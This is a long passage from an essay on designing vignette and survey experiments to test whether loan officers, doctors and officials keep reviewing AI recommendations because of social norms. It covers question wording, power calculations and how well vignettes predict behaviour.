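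Most importantly, none of the three studies varied what other people thought *should* be done. Kornowicz and colleagues left this out on purpose, to isolate the effect of what others did. Bicchieri and Xiao varied both kinds of expectation, but for a choice about sharing money. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* argues that experiments like theirs reveal how beliefs relate to choices, but that calling them measurements of social norms would be an overstatement.

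### What if other banks visibly dropped sign-off?

If the 2009 result carries over to lending, bankers follow what others do when it conflicts with what others think is right. Sign-off could then decline even while most bankers still approve of it.

Suppose ten lenders compete in the same market, and each has a head of credit who thinks a person should approve every loan. Three of the lenders drop sign-off to save money and start advertising instant decisions. The other seven heads of credit can see this, but they can't see that most of their counterparts, perhaps including those at the three lenders, still think sign-off is right. If one of the seven will keep sign-off only if she believes at least 80% of lenders have it, she will now drop it too, because only seven of the ten do. Six lenders will then have sign-off, which may be too few for another head of credit to keep it.

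After five lenders have dropped sign-off, the remaining heads of credit may also reasonably infer that others in the profession no longer think it should be done. Both expectations would then be gone, even though nobody's own view had changed.

One of several reasons to doubt that this would happen is that nobody could punish the dividers in the Dictator Game. In the version of the Ultimatum Game with the coin toss, second players could punish first players by rejecting their offers. About half of the first players expected most people to reject an offer of $2, and only 12% made that offer. The games differ in other ways too, but other people's opinions probably matter more when those people can act on them.

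Many people who sign off on decisions face stronger sanctions than a rejected offer. A doctor who stops reviewing prescriptions could lose her licence, even if many of her colleagues have stopped too. An EU bank that has no exception under Article 22 can't lawfully automate its refusals just because its competitors have. In these cases, the law or the profession would have to change before expectations could have much effect on whether a person signs, but expectations could still affect how carefully she reviews the decision.

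How much money or effort it takes to follow a norm also matters. In Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment, 69% of players gave at least 20 cents when the message mentioned that amount, but only 56% gave at least 50 cents when it mentioned 50. Signing takes an officer much less effort than reviewing, so if she hears that officers elsewhere have become less careful, she may stop reading files long before she stops signing them. Even the signatures may be expensive for the head of credit, who has to pay for the officers' time.

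It's also unclear how a bank would fare if it kept sign-off after its competitors dropped it. In the consulting story, people who relied on a human when others used AI felt little extra regret, which suggests that the bank's managers could easily accept being different. But participants in the admissions study were much less forgiving of human mistakes once algorithms were the usual choice, so the managers might find their decision harder to defend to customers or shareholders.

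Finally, whether other banks drop sign-off could depend largely on how people react to the first few that do. If newspapers and regulators criticise those banks, other bankers will learn that sign-off is becoming less common, but also that people still object to its absence. As with the litter swept into a pile, this visible disapproval might stop others from following. If nobody complains, the remaining bankers will have little evidence that anyone still cares.

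## What should a vignette experiment ask and vary?

A bank is unlikely to drop sign-off at randomly chosen branches so that researchers can study how its loan officers respond. Researchers who study child marriage similarly can't ask fathers to marry off their daughters as an experiment. Bicchieri and colleagues proposed in 2014 that researchers in such cases combine a survey with short stories about an invented person.

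In the survey, a father gives the ages at which his daughters married, lists the advantages and disadvantages of an early marriage for him, and says whether he thinks it is good for girls to marry before 18. He then estimates how many of 100 married women in his community married before 18, and how many of 100 older men think this is good. The questions about other people have to match the questions about conduct and opinion. If researchers ask men whether early marriage is "good" but ask the father how many of them consider it a "duty", they can't tell whether his guess was right.

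The survey can show that a father holds an expectation, and the stories are meant to test whether it influences him. In one story, a respectable family wants their son to marry Mr Badji's daughter, who is 15 and still at school. In some versions, most girls in the village marry before 16, and in others most finish high school first. Further versions vary what the villagers say a good father does. Participants predict what Mr Badji will do. If their predictions depend on the version, what neighbours do or think probably matters to people like the participants. A researcher can also replace the villagers with a mother-in-law or a religious leader to find out who belongs to the reference network.

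A hypothetical question is easier to answer when it is about an invented character. A father asked to imagine his whole village turning against child marriage may just reply that it never will, and a loan officer asked to imagine her bank turning against human sign-off might say the same.

### The method in nine countries

Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues (2021), in *In science we (should) trust*, used such a story during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April and May 2020, they surveyed 11,558 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Italy, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Participants read about "somebody like you" in a very similar country. Either most or few residents there were keeping their distance from others and staying at home, and either most or few believed that one should. Each participant read one of the four versions, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely the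 person was to comply. These are the average ratings for keeping one's distance:

| | Most believe one should | Few believe one should |
|---|---|---|
| Most do it | 7.63 | 5.78 |
| Few do it | 6.08 | 4.88 |

The ratings for staying at home were almost the same. Predicted compliance was about 55% higher when both expectations were high than when both were low, and significantly higher in every country. Approval alone raised the rating by 1.20 points and practice alone by 0.90, but the two together raised it by 2.75, which is 0.65 more than the sum of their separate effects. This roughly fits a social norm, though in a pure case neither expectation would have an effect alone.

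The same design can reveal a descriptive norm. Bicchieri, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding*, told mothers in Mali about Mariam, a newcomer to a community who has just had her first child. When few mothers there fed their babies only breast milk and few people thought a good mother should, participants had an estimated chance of about 40% of expecting Mariam to do so. Approval alone raised it to 49%, practice alone to 78%, and both together to 80%. Since approval added little, the researchers concluded that exclusive breastfeeding was closer to a descriptive norm.

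A study of sign-off should fix several problems with the COVID-19 story. "Most" could mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another. Every version included information about other people, so we can't tell whether high expectations raised predicted compliance or low ones reduced it. The story also left out whether the law required people to stay at home and how likely the person was to catch the virus. The risk is higher if few residents stay at home, so changing what others did could also have changed participants' beliefs about that risk.

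### A loan story in five versions

The following story is for loan officers. All participants read this part:

> Anna has just joined a bank in a country much like yours. She handles applications for personal loans of about €10,000. A computer model recommends approving or refusing each one. Until now, a loan officer has spent ten minutes reading each file and has approved or changed the recommendation before the customer heard anything. The bank now lets each loan officer choose whether to continue this review or let the model's recommendations take effect without it. The law allows both. Independent auditors judged 90 out of 100 decisions correct without the review and 91 out of 100 with it. The bank bears the cost of any mistake, and Anna's choice doesn't affect her pay. Her colleagues can see what she chooses.

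In four of the versions, the story continues: "Comparable lenders give their loan officers the same choice." It then ends with one of these pairs of sentences:

| Version | What others do | What others think |
|---|---|---|
| Common and approved | "At 85% of these lenders, loan officers have kept the review." | "In an anonymous survey, 85% of loan officers at these lenders said that a loan officer should review every decision." |
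| Common but not approved | "At 85% of these lenders, loan officers have kept the review." | "In an anonymous survey, 20% of loan officers at these lenders said that a loan officer should review every decision." |
| Rare but approved | "At 20% of these lenders, loan officers have kept the review." | "In an anonymous survey, 85% of loan officers at these lenders said that a loan officer should review every decision." |
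| Rare and not approved | "At 20% of these lenders, loan officers have kept the review." | "In an anonymous survey, 20% of loan officers at these lenders said that a loan officer should review every decision." |

The fifth version ends after the shared part. Comparing it with the others shows whether high figures encourage sign-off, low figures discourage it, or both.

The figures are far enough apart to fall on either side of most people's thresholds, including that of someone who needs to see 80% of her peers comply. Figures of 100% and 0% would be further apart, but few participants would believe them. The figures don't deceive anyone, because the lenders are invented. The researcher should still remind participants at the end that the figures are fictional, or a loan officer might repeat them at work as fact.

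The story also specifies whose conduct and opinions the figures describe. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) report in *Nudging with Care* that people tend to choose the interpretation that suits them when it is unclear which group's conduct a figure describes. For example, a loan officer who wants to stop reviewing could dismiss a figure about "most banks" as applying to banks with worse models.

### When readers infer approval from practice

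A reader who learns only that 20% of lenders have kept the review may conclude that few loan officers approve of it. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), participants rated behaviours such as talking in a library before and after learning that either 20% or 80% of people in a story behaved that way. Across studies with 2,671 people, participants thought others approved more of a behaviour after learning it was common, and less after learning it was rare. They also changed their own moral judgements, but less than their beliefs about what others approved of.

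Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people also infer practice from approval, and that they confuse the two when recalling what they have read. Bicchieri and Dimant think this inference is weaker than the one from practice to approval, because people know that others don't always do what they recommend.

For this reason, the four main versions give both figures. Participants may still doubt the figures when they conflict, for example by assuming that loan officers who have stopped reviewing can't really believe in reviewing. The researcher should therefore ask participants afterwards what they believe about each figure. A small pilot showing each participant only one figure would show how much they infer about the other.

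### What the story keeps fixed

The shared part of the story settles six details that readers might otherwise fill in differently depending on the version:

| Detail | In the story | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The law allows both choices. | Readers might think that 85% of lenders keep the review because they have to. |
| Accuracy | Review raises correct decisions from 90 to 91 in 100. | Readers might take other lenders' practice as evidence that review works. |
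| Cost of review | It takes ten minutes a file and doesn't affect Anna's pay. | Readers might assume that lenders dropped the review because it was expensive. |
| Liability | The bank bears the cost of any mistake. | Readers might expect Anna to protect herself from blame. |
| Meaning of sign-off | Anna reads the file and can change the decision. | Some readers might picture a careful review and others a click. |
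| Visibility | Colleagues can see her choice. | Readers might disagree about whether anyone could criticise her. |

Ten minutes is a guess. If nearly everyone in a pilot expects Anna to continue regardless of what others do, the review is too easy, and if nearly everyone expects her to stop, it is too burdensome. The researcher should adjust the time until predictions for the fifth version fall between these extremes.

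A second stage should vary the meaning of sign-off and its effect on accuracy, because people may hold a norm about one kind of sign-off and not another. Simply replacing the review with a click would also make it cheaper and less useful, so the researcher couldn't tell which change mattered. Three forms of sign-off would avoid this:

- a ten-minute review that raises correct decisions from 90 to 91 in 100
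- a ten-minute review that leaves them at 90
- a ten-minute approval form that Anna signs without opening the file, which also leaves them at 90

Comparing responses to the two reviews shows how much accuracy matters. Comparing responses to the useless review and the form shows whether people value reading the file even when it changes nothing. Combining the three kinds of sign-off with the four pairs of figures gives 12 versions of the vignette.

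Legal duty and liability should stay fixed in both stages. Either could keep Anna reviewing regardless of what she expected of others, which would make the influence of expectations harder to detect. The time should also stay fixed, at a value based on the pilot.

### The same story for a recruiter, a doctor and an official

The structure can stay the same in other fields, but some details have to change.

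| | Recruiter | Doctor | Benefits official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Software recommends rejecting an applicant for an entry-level job. | An AI system recommends renewing a common prescription. | Software recommends stopping a housing benefit. |
| Review | She reads the application before the rejection goes out. | She checks the patient's record before the pharmacy receives the renewal. | She reads the claimant's file before the letter goes out. |
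| Whom the figures describe | Comparable employers and their recruiters | Comparable clinics and their doctors | Comparable agencies and their caseworkers |
| Extra detail | The hiring manager accepts either choice. | The licensing board has confirmed that neither choice puts her licence at risk. | Her superiors have no target for how many benefits she stops. |

The doctor's story is about renewals because the law in most places requires a doctor to prescribe. Readers could more easily imagine an exception for a repeat prescription. An error rate of 10% would alarm doctors more than bankers, so the doctor's story could use 98 and 99 correct decisions in 100, which keeps the benefit of review at one decision in 100. Because the stories differ in these ways, comparing versions within one field will be more reliable than comparing fields.

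### Questions before the story

Participants first answer questions about their own work. For loan officers, a short introduction could precede these questions: "At some lenders, loan officers read the file before approving each of the model's recommendations. At other lenders, they don't." Bicchieri and colleagues used a similar opening in Mali to make either answer seem acceptable.

| | What it measures | Wording | Payment |
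|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conduct | "In your last working week, did you read the file before approving each of the model's recommendations?" (yes or no) | None |
| 2 | Reasons | "What do you gain and what do you lose by reading the file first?" | None |
| 3 | Factual belief | "If a loan officer read the files for 100 recommendations, how many of the model's mistakes would she correct?" | None |
| 4 | Personal normative belief | "Should a loan officer read the file before approving each recommendation?" (yes or no) | None |
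| 5 | Empirical expectation | "We asked other loan officers in your country question 1. Out of 100, how many do you think answered yes?" | €2 if within 5 of the true figure |
| 6 | Normative expectation | "We also asked them question 4. Out of 100, how many do you think answered yes?" | €2 if within 5 of the true figure |

Questions 5 and 6 repeat earlier questions so that the researcher can check the guesses against real answers. A group of loan officers has to answer questions 1 and 4 first; otherwise the phrase "we asked" would be untrue.

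In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß tested whether payment makes such guesses more accurate. The 438 participants, all in the UK, played a Dictator Game in December 2024. Most considered a fair division "very appropriate". When participants could earn 25p by guessing the most common answer, 41% got it right, compared with 28% when correct guesses were unpaid. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Plaß used a one-sided test and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed significance. But paying for guesses costs little, and if an employer doesn't let its staff accept money, the researcher could offer a donation to charity.

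One reason to ask these questions after the story is that thinking about norms might influence what people predict. Several earlier experiments found that asking about beliefs first changed people's choices. Plaß found no significant difference, but with about 110 people in each group, the study could have missed a small one.

The reasons for asking first seem stronger. Deutchman and colleagues found that figures like those in Anna's story change what people believe about others, so after reading it a loan officer might no longer report what she had expected of her real colleagues. Knowing about a coming choice can also distort beliefs. Bicchieri and Dimant describe an experiment in which participants judged whether most people in an earlier group had lied about the roll of a die. Of those who didn't know that they would later have a chance to lie themselves, 47.2% thought most had lied,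 compared with 62.8% of those who did know, presumably because this belief made lying easier to excuse.

The survey should therefore begin with questions 1 to 6 and not mention that a story will follow. A few unrelated questions between these and the story would make the connection less obvious, and Deutchman and colleagues used trivia questions in a similar way. To check for order effects, the researcher could show the story first to a random quarter of participants.

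### When people give the respectable answer

A loan officer who signs without reading may not admit it, especially if her bank's rules prohibit it. She may also claim to believe in review because she thinks a good loan officer would. If many officers do this, their personal normative beliefs will look closer to their normative expectations than they are, and the survey could miss pluralistic ignorance.

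Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, studied this problem in surveys that ask people for their own views and then ask them to guess others' views. Their exploratory results suggest that the problem depends partly on whether people know they have a reason to misreport their own views. The researcher should therefore recruit loan officers without their employers' involvement, promise that no employer will see individual answers, and avoid presenting the survey as a compliance check.

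Bicchieri and colleagues also recommend a method that hides individual answers. Each participant secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on tails and tells the truth if it lands on heads. If 20 out of 100 people answer "no", about 40 of the 100 would truthfully answer "no". But *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, warns that they can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive than it is. The coin would also prevent the researcher from comparing a person's own view with her prediction about Anna. Sign-off is less sensitive than child marriage, so anonymity is probably enough.

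### Questions after the story

| | What it measures | Wording | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Prediction | "How likely is Anna to keep reviewing every decision?" (0 to 10) | None |
| 8 | Explanation | "Why do you think so?" | None |
| 9 | Own choice | "In Anna's place, how likely would you be to keep reviewing every decision?" (0 to 10) | None |
| 10 | Personal normative belief | "Should Anna keep reviewing every decision?" (yes or no) | None |
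| 11 | Appropriateness | "How socially appropriate would it be for Anna to stop the review?" (very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate) | €2 for matching the most common answer among loan officers who read the same version |
| 12 | Sanctions | "Suppose Anna stops and nothing goes wrong. Out of 10 colleagues, how many would criticise her?" | None |
| 13 | Belief about practice | "At how many out of 100 comparable lenders do you think loan officers have kept the review?" | None |
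| 14 | Belief about approval | "Out of 100 loan officers at those lenders, how many do you think believe that a loan officer should review every decision?" | None |
| 15 | Understanding | "Does the law require Anna to review decisions? Would she have to pay for a mistake?" (yes, no or not sure) | None |

The answers to question 7 are the main result. The researcher can't pay participants for accurate answers to it, because Anna doesn't exist. Question 11 is a Krupka-Weber task, so the researcher can pay participants for matching the most common answer. Question 12 specifies that nothing goes wrong, to separate criticism for breaking a rule from blame for a bad loan.

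Participants will probably project their own views onto Anna. Bicchieri and colleagues consider this useful, because someone who imagines herself in Anna's place reveals how she would react. It also doesn't bias the comparison between versions, since random assignment gives each version a similar mix of views. However, participants who strongly believe in review may predict that Anna will continue whatever figures the vignette gives, which could hide the influence of expectations on people with weaker views.

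Participants may also think that Anna is less conscientious than they are. In Bicchieri and colleagues' COVID-19 study, about three-quarters of participants said they had kept their distance before the lockdown, but on average they thought only 45% of other residents had. Predictions about "somebody like you" might therefore reflect a low opinion of other people. Question 9 helps detect this, although participants are also more likely to give the respectable answer to it. If the figures influence answers to both questions in the same way, neither problem can easily explain the result.

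People can still fill in missing details. One reader might assume that Anna's manager secretly wants her to stop, and another that the auditors were wrong. Questions 8 and 15 can reveal such assumptions in a pilot, so the researcher can correct the wording before the main study. She shouldn't add a sentence for every possible assumption, because participants may not read a long story carefully. In the main study, her analysis should include participants who misunderstood a detail. If one version is more confusing than the others, excluding them could make the groups no longer comparable.

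### Does a prediction tell us what people would do?

Even clear and honest answers may not predict what people will do. In *Vignette Analysis* (2022), Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer include a review of experiments published between 1982 and 2018. According to the review, it remains unclear how well answers about hypothetical situations predict behaviour.

To test this for sign-off, the researcher could ask some of the loan officers to decide on ten practice applications with a model's recommendations. The software would record whether they opened each file before approving it. Before starting, the officers would be told how many people in an earlier session had opened the files and how many had said that people should. Here the figures describe real people, so they have to be true. To vary them, the researcher could run several earlier sessions and choose which one to mention, as in Bicchieri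 and Xiao's Dictator Game experiment.

### Who should take part?

Most participants should be people who sign off on a machine's decisions at work, because a social norm depends on what they expect of one another. A member of the public can predict what Anna will do, but has no colleagues who review loans and may never have thought about whether loan reviewers should do so. Heads of credit and their counterparts in other fields should also take part, since they often decide whether the organisation keeps sign-off. Their vignette would describe a manager making that choice for the whole bank.

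Professionals are harder to recruit than the public, but the experiments with HR and banking staff and with Dutch civil servants each had more than 1,300 participants. Researchers should record how many people decline, because loan officers who agree to a survey about review may take review more seriously than those who decline.

Members of the public should take part because they are the applicants, patients and claimants, and their views may differ from those of professionals in ways that neither group expects. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people, from either a reader's or a writer's perspective, whether a writer should disclose the use of AI. Readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure even more necessary, while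 writers thought it less necessary. Similarly, applicants might want a review most when loan officers see the least need for one.

Members of the public can't answer question 1, but they can answer question 4 and guess how many loan officers said yes to each question. Loan officers could also guess how many members of the public said yes to question 4. The two sets of guesses will show whether loan officers underestimate how much applicants want a review, and whether applicants overestimate how many loan officers read the files.

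## How should the results of such an experiment be read?

The main result is the share of participants who predict that Anna, the loan officer in the story, will keep reviewing decisions. They answer on a scale from 0 to 10, so suppose the researcher counts 6 or more as a prediction that she will. These three sets of results are invented:

| Version of the story | Social norm | Descriptive norm | No dependence on expectations |
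|---|---|---|---|
| Common and approved | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Common but not approved | 45% | 77% | 82% |
| Rare but approved | 42% | 40% | 83% |
| Rare and not approved | 38% | 38% | 81% |

The researcher finds the effect of other people's practice by comparing versions that differ only in whether the review is common or rare. In the first set of results, common practice adds 80 − 42 = 38 points when people approve of the review and 45 − 38 = 7 points when they don't, an average of 22.5. Approval adds 80 − 45 = 35 points when the review is common and 42 − 38 = 4 points when it is rare, an average of 19.5. The interaction is how much the effect of one factor changes with the other, which is 38 − 7 = 35 − 4 = 31 points.

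| | Social norm | Descriptive norm | No dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of practice | 22.5 | 39.5 | 1 |
| Average effect of approval | 19.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Interaction | 31 | 1 | 0 |

*Unlocking the Role of Social Norms*, a study of women's use of public toilets in India, uses a simpler rule. It counts behaviour as following a social norm if both empirical and normative expectations influence it. By this rule, results of 80, 60, 60 and 40 would indicate a social norm, although the interaction is zero. But a person who needs both expectations shouldn't respond to either one alone, so a large interaction is better evidence of a social norm than two separate effects.

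The descriptive pattern would be slightly surprising in Anna's case. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, empirical expectations may be enough when people only need to coordinate, but a rule that goes against self-interest usually needs normative expectations as well. Reviewing goes against Anna's self-interest because it takes her ten minutes a file. If approval made no difference, the researcher should check whether participants believed the approval figures.

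### When the figures make no difference

The last pattern fits a moral rule, prudence or a legal duty, because each would give Anna a reason to continue whatever others did or thought. It would also appear if participants ignored the figures. Suppose participants who read that 20% of lenders had kept the review later guessed 60%, while those who read 85% guessed 85%. The two groups' beliefs would differ by only 25 points instead of 65, so the experiment would hardly have tested the effect of other lenders' practice.

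A small study could also miss a real effect. With 200 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 1-point effect of practice would run from about −10 to 12 points. With 3,100, it would run from about −2 to 4, so any real effect would probably be small.

If participants believed the figures and the study was large enough, the researcher can change the story to separate the remaining explanations:

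| Possible reason for continuing | Change to the story | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The regulator confirms in writing that nobody has to review decisions. | Fewer people predict that Anna continues. |
| Prudence: catching mistakes | The review no longer improves accuracy. | Fewer people predict that she continues. |
| Prudence: protecting herself | The bank keeps no record of who reviewed a file. | Fewer people predict that she continues. |
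| Moral rule | Any of these changes | Predictions hardly change. |

In the original story, the law already allows both choices and the bank pays for mistakes, but participants may have overlooked this or not believed it. Habit could also persist after all three changes. The researcher could distinguish habit from a moral rule by asking whether Anna would wrong the applicants if she stopped.

### How many participants does the study need?

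Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% test, which would find an effect 5% of the time if there were none. The true effect then has to be at least 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance. For an effect of 10 points, the standard error can be at most 10 ÷ 2.8, or 3.57 points.

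An average effect compares one half of the participants with the other. If 50% of one half and 60% of the other predict that Anna continues, the variances of their answers are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With *N* participants in total, the squared standard error is (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ (*N*/2), or 0.98/*N*. This equals 0.0357² when *N* is about 770.

The interaction combines the averages of four quarters of the participants instead of two halves. Each quarter has half as many people as a half would, which doubles the variance of its average, and there are twice as many averages. The squared standard error is therefore four times as large, about 3.92/*N*, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 3,100 participants. The fifth version of the story, which gives no figures, would require roughly another 775.

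Interactions are often smaller than average effects, which makes them even harder to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that an interaction is half as large as the average effect, which multiplies the required sample by another four. The ratio was similar in the COVID-19 experiment in nine countries, where the interaction was 0.65 points on the ten-point scale and the average effects of practice and approval were about 1.2 and 1.5. Detecting the interaction with the same power would take 14 to 22 times as many people as detecting those effects.

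A pure social norm would be much easier to detect. If the results were 80, 40, 40 and 40, the interaction would be 40 points and each average effect only 20. Detecting even the 31-point interaction in the invented results would take only about 300 participants. But the researcher doesn't know in advance how large the interaction will be. With 1,300 participants, about as many as in the earlier experiments with professionals, she could reliably detect only interactions of about 15 points or more.

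*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. One remedy it suggests is planning a specific comparison in advance. The researcher could compare the common and approved version with the average of the other three. The difference is about 38 points (80 − 41.7) in the social norm results, but it is also 28 points in the descriptive norm results, so she would have to check that the other three versions gave similar results to one another.

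Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. Suppose the estimated effect of practice is 12 points when people approve and 8 points when they don't, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first effect is significant, so a researcher might conclude that practice matters only with approval. But the difference between the two effects is 4 points with a standard error of about 7, so these results are not evidence of an interaction.

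### Different people behind the same average

The social norm results don't mean that every loan officer follows a social norm. This mixture of people would produce exactly the same percentages:

| Share of participants | When they would keep the review |
|---|---|
| 38% | Always |
| 7% | Only if it is common |
| 4% | Only if others approve |
| 31% | Only if it is common and others approve |
| 20% | Never |

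When the review is both common and approved, every group except the last keeps it, for a total of 80%. When it is common but not approved, only the first two groups keep it, for a total of 45%.

Other mixtures are possible. The results of 80, 60, 60 and 40, which have no interaction, could come from a population in which nobody needs both expectations. Even the results with no dependence could come from a mixture of officers who copy their colleagues and an equal number who do the opposite, perhaps because they think somebody has to keep checking.

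To find out, the researcher can give each participant all four versions in random order, with different names and banks. Someone who keeps the review in all four doesn't depend on either expectation, while someone who keeps it only when it is both common and approved needs both. This works best when participants are asked what they would do themselves, because their predictions about Anna may describe what they think a typical officer would do.

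Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found a mixed population with a similar method. In their computer game, participants moved a circle past a traffic light and lost money every second. The rule was to wait for green, which cost them about half their earnings. Participants were anonymous, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. One group of 159 people decided whether to wait in each of five scenarios, which ranged from at most 20% of others waiting to more than 80%. Another 158 people faced the same range of scenarios for the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule.

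| Participant's choices | When others' practice varied | When others' disapproval varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 20% | 19% |
| Never waited | 34% | 29% |
| Waited only above some threshold | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

When practice varied, the average share who waited rose from 28.5% to 56%. More than half of the participants didn't respond to practice at all, though the averages alone could suggest that it influenced everybody a little. Gächter and colleagues varied only one expectation at a time, so we can't tell how many people needed both.

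Repeated stories also have disadvantages. Participants can easily guess what the researcher is testing, so she should also analyse everyone's first story separately. Participants also make mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake, an officer who would always keep the review has only a 66% chance of saying so all four times. One person's answers also tend to be similar, so Verneuer-Emre and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which account for this.

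### Does the norm exist in real workplaces?

The experiment can show that people would respond to certain expectations, but not that they hold them now. For example, loan officers might produce the results expected of a social norm even if they all believed that their real colleagues had stopped reviewing automated decisions years ago.

The survey questions before the story show how many officers already hold each expectation. Suppose 60% of officers think review is both common and approved in real life, 20% think it is only common, 5% think it is only approved and 15% think it is neither. Combining these shares with the social norm results gives 0.60 × 80 + 0.20 × 45 + 0.05 × 42 + 0.15 × 38, so about 65% of officers would be expected to review. If they all lost both expectations, the predicted rate would fall to 38%, so current expectations would account for about 27 percentage points of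 it. This estimate is rough because it assumes that officers with different expectations would respond to the figures in the same way.

Responses to the version without figures, which tells participants nothing about other lenders, can suggest what they already assume. If 78% think Anna will continue, they may assume that review is common and approved. If only 40% think so, they probably don't assume this.

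This version also helps predict how loan officers would react to news about other banks. Desmet and Engel (2021), in *People are conditional rule followers*, found that people followed an arbitrary rule more when others did, but no less when they learned that few others did. Gächter and colleagues found nearly the opposite when participants watched others play. Seeing others wait made little difference, but 55% of participants waited after seeing all six others break the rule, compared with 77% of those who watched nobody. If loan officers behave like the participants in the second study, news that other banks have dropped sign-off could matter more than news that they have kept it.

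### Do vignette answers predict real conduct?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed similar descriptions to 1,979 Swiss citizens in five formats and compared their answers with the real votes.

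In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The most accurate survey format, a table with two applicants side by side, reproduced this penalty closely. Across all the characteristics, its estimates differed from the real effects by 2 percentage points on average. However, it predicted that voters would reject 21% of applicants, when they had rejected 37%. A survey can therefore identify what influences a decision while giving a poor estimate of how often people make it.

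Short stories about one applicant at a time, the format closest to Anna's story, did worse, showing no statistically significant effect of nationality. Participants may have paid less attention, since 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best format. An experiment using Anna's story might similarly underestimate how much officers depend on one another. The researcher could add a version that describes officers at two banks side by side, though this would make the study's purpose more obvious.

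The evidence from hiring is much less encouraging. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name reduced the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points when employers received the applications, but made no difference in the survey.

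Employers may have wanted to seem unprejudiced, but this can't be the whole explanation. The survey also showed a 5-point penalty for having dropped out of higher education, which employers didn't impose in practice. Restricting the analysis to people who seemed less concerned with giving respectable answers, or who took more time, didn't bring the survey results closer to what employers actually did.

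Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 comparisons of this kind. Vignettes often identified the causes of behaviour when it required little effort or sacrifice, or when norms were weak. They were poor at this when norms were strong and the behaviour was demanding, as in hiring and regulatory compliance. If this applies to sign-off, answers about signing may be more reliable than answers about reading files, which takes much more effort.

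### Are social norms and moral rules really different?

In *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games*, Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) doubt that the experiment's categories are as distinct as Bicchieri thinks. They accept that people usually follow norms conditionally, but suspect that hardly anyone would keep following a costly norm if she expected nobody else at all to follow it. If so, few people follow moral rules in Bicchieri's sense.

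Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, add that a moral rule that nobody else accepts, like one against signing documents in green ink, would barely make sense to us. They also argue that separating moral rules from social norms would exclude many of the practices Bicchieri wants to explain, such as female genital mutilation, because people have strong moral views about them.

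If the results show no dependence on what other lenders do, officers may still care what applicants, auditors or their families think. Ross and Wang emphasise that people belong to several reference networks and may express different preferences in each. The researcher could test this by replacing the figures about loan officers with figures about one of these other groups.

Ross and Wang also question what surveys measure. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat beliefs and preferences as descriptions that people use to make sense of behaviour, including their own, rather than as private states to be discovered. An officer who has never had to defend the review may have no settled view of it until a researcher asks. Another may have a view but hide it from both the researcher and her colleagues. Ross and Wang expect that norms people privately reject will collapse suddenly once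 enough of them say so, whereas practices based only on mistakes about what is normal tend to change gradually.

A defender of Bicchieri could reply that unconditional rule-following isn't so rare, since about a fifth of Gächter and colleagues' participants chose to wait in every scenario, although waiting cost them money. But this doesn't fully answer the objection about a costly rule that *nobody* else follows, because the stakes were small and even the scenario with the fewest others waiting allowed for up to 20% of them to wait.

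The objection about scope seems weaker, because people who talk about a practice in moral terms can still follow it conditionally.

Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that people may never have thought about, and Ross and Wang say that we attribute beliefs on the basis of "actual or hypothetical probes". Both views support using a vignette, which is a hypothetical probe, to study how officers would respond, but they don't solve the problem of officers who hide their views.

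Ross, Stirling and Tummolini raise the further difficulty that norms can change people's preferences over time. A recruit who reviews files only because her colleagues do may come to value the review for its own sake. A single experiment would not detect this change, so the researcher should repeat it with the same recruits a year or two later.

### Checking the results in real organisations

Changes in real rules can reveal differences that a survey might miss. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* describes what happened when European countries stopped requiring face masks in spring 2022. In most of them, almost everyone stopped wearing masks at once, but in Germany many people continued. While masks were compulsory, nobody could have seen this difference from behaviour alone.

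The closest equivalent for sign-off would be a study at a bank that makes the review optional, as Anna's does. The researcher would survey the bank's officers before the change, then use its software to record how often they open files before approving a recommendation. If the vignette results are a good guide, officers who think their colleagues still review files and approve of doing so should be more likely to keep reviewing than other officers.

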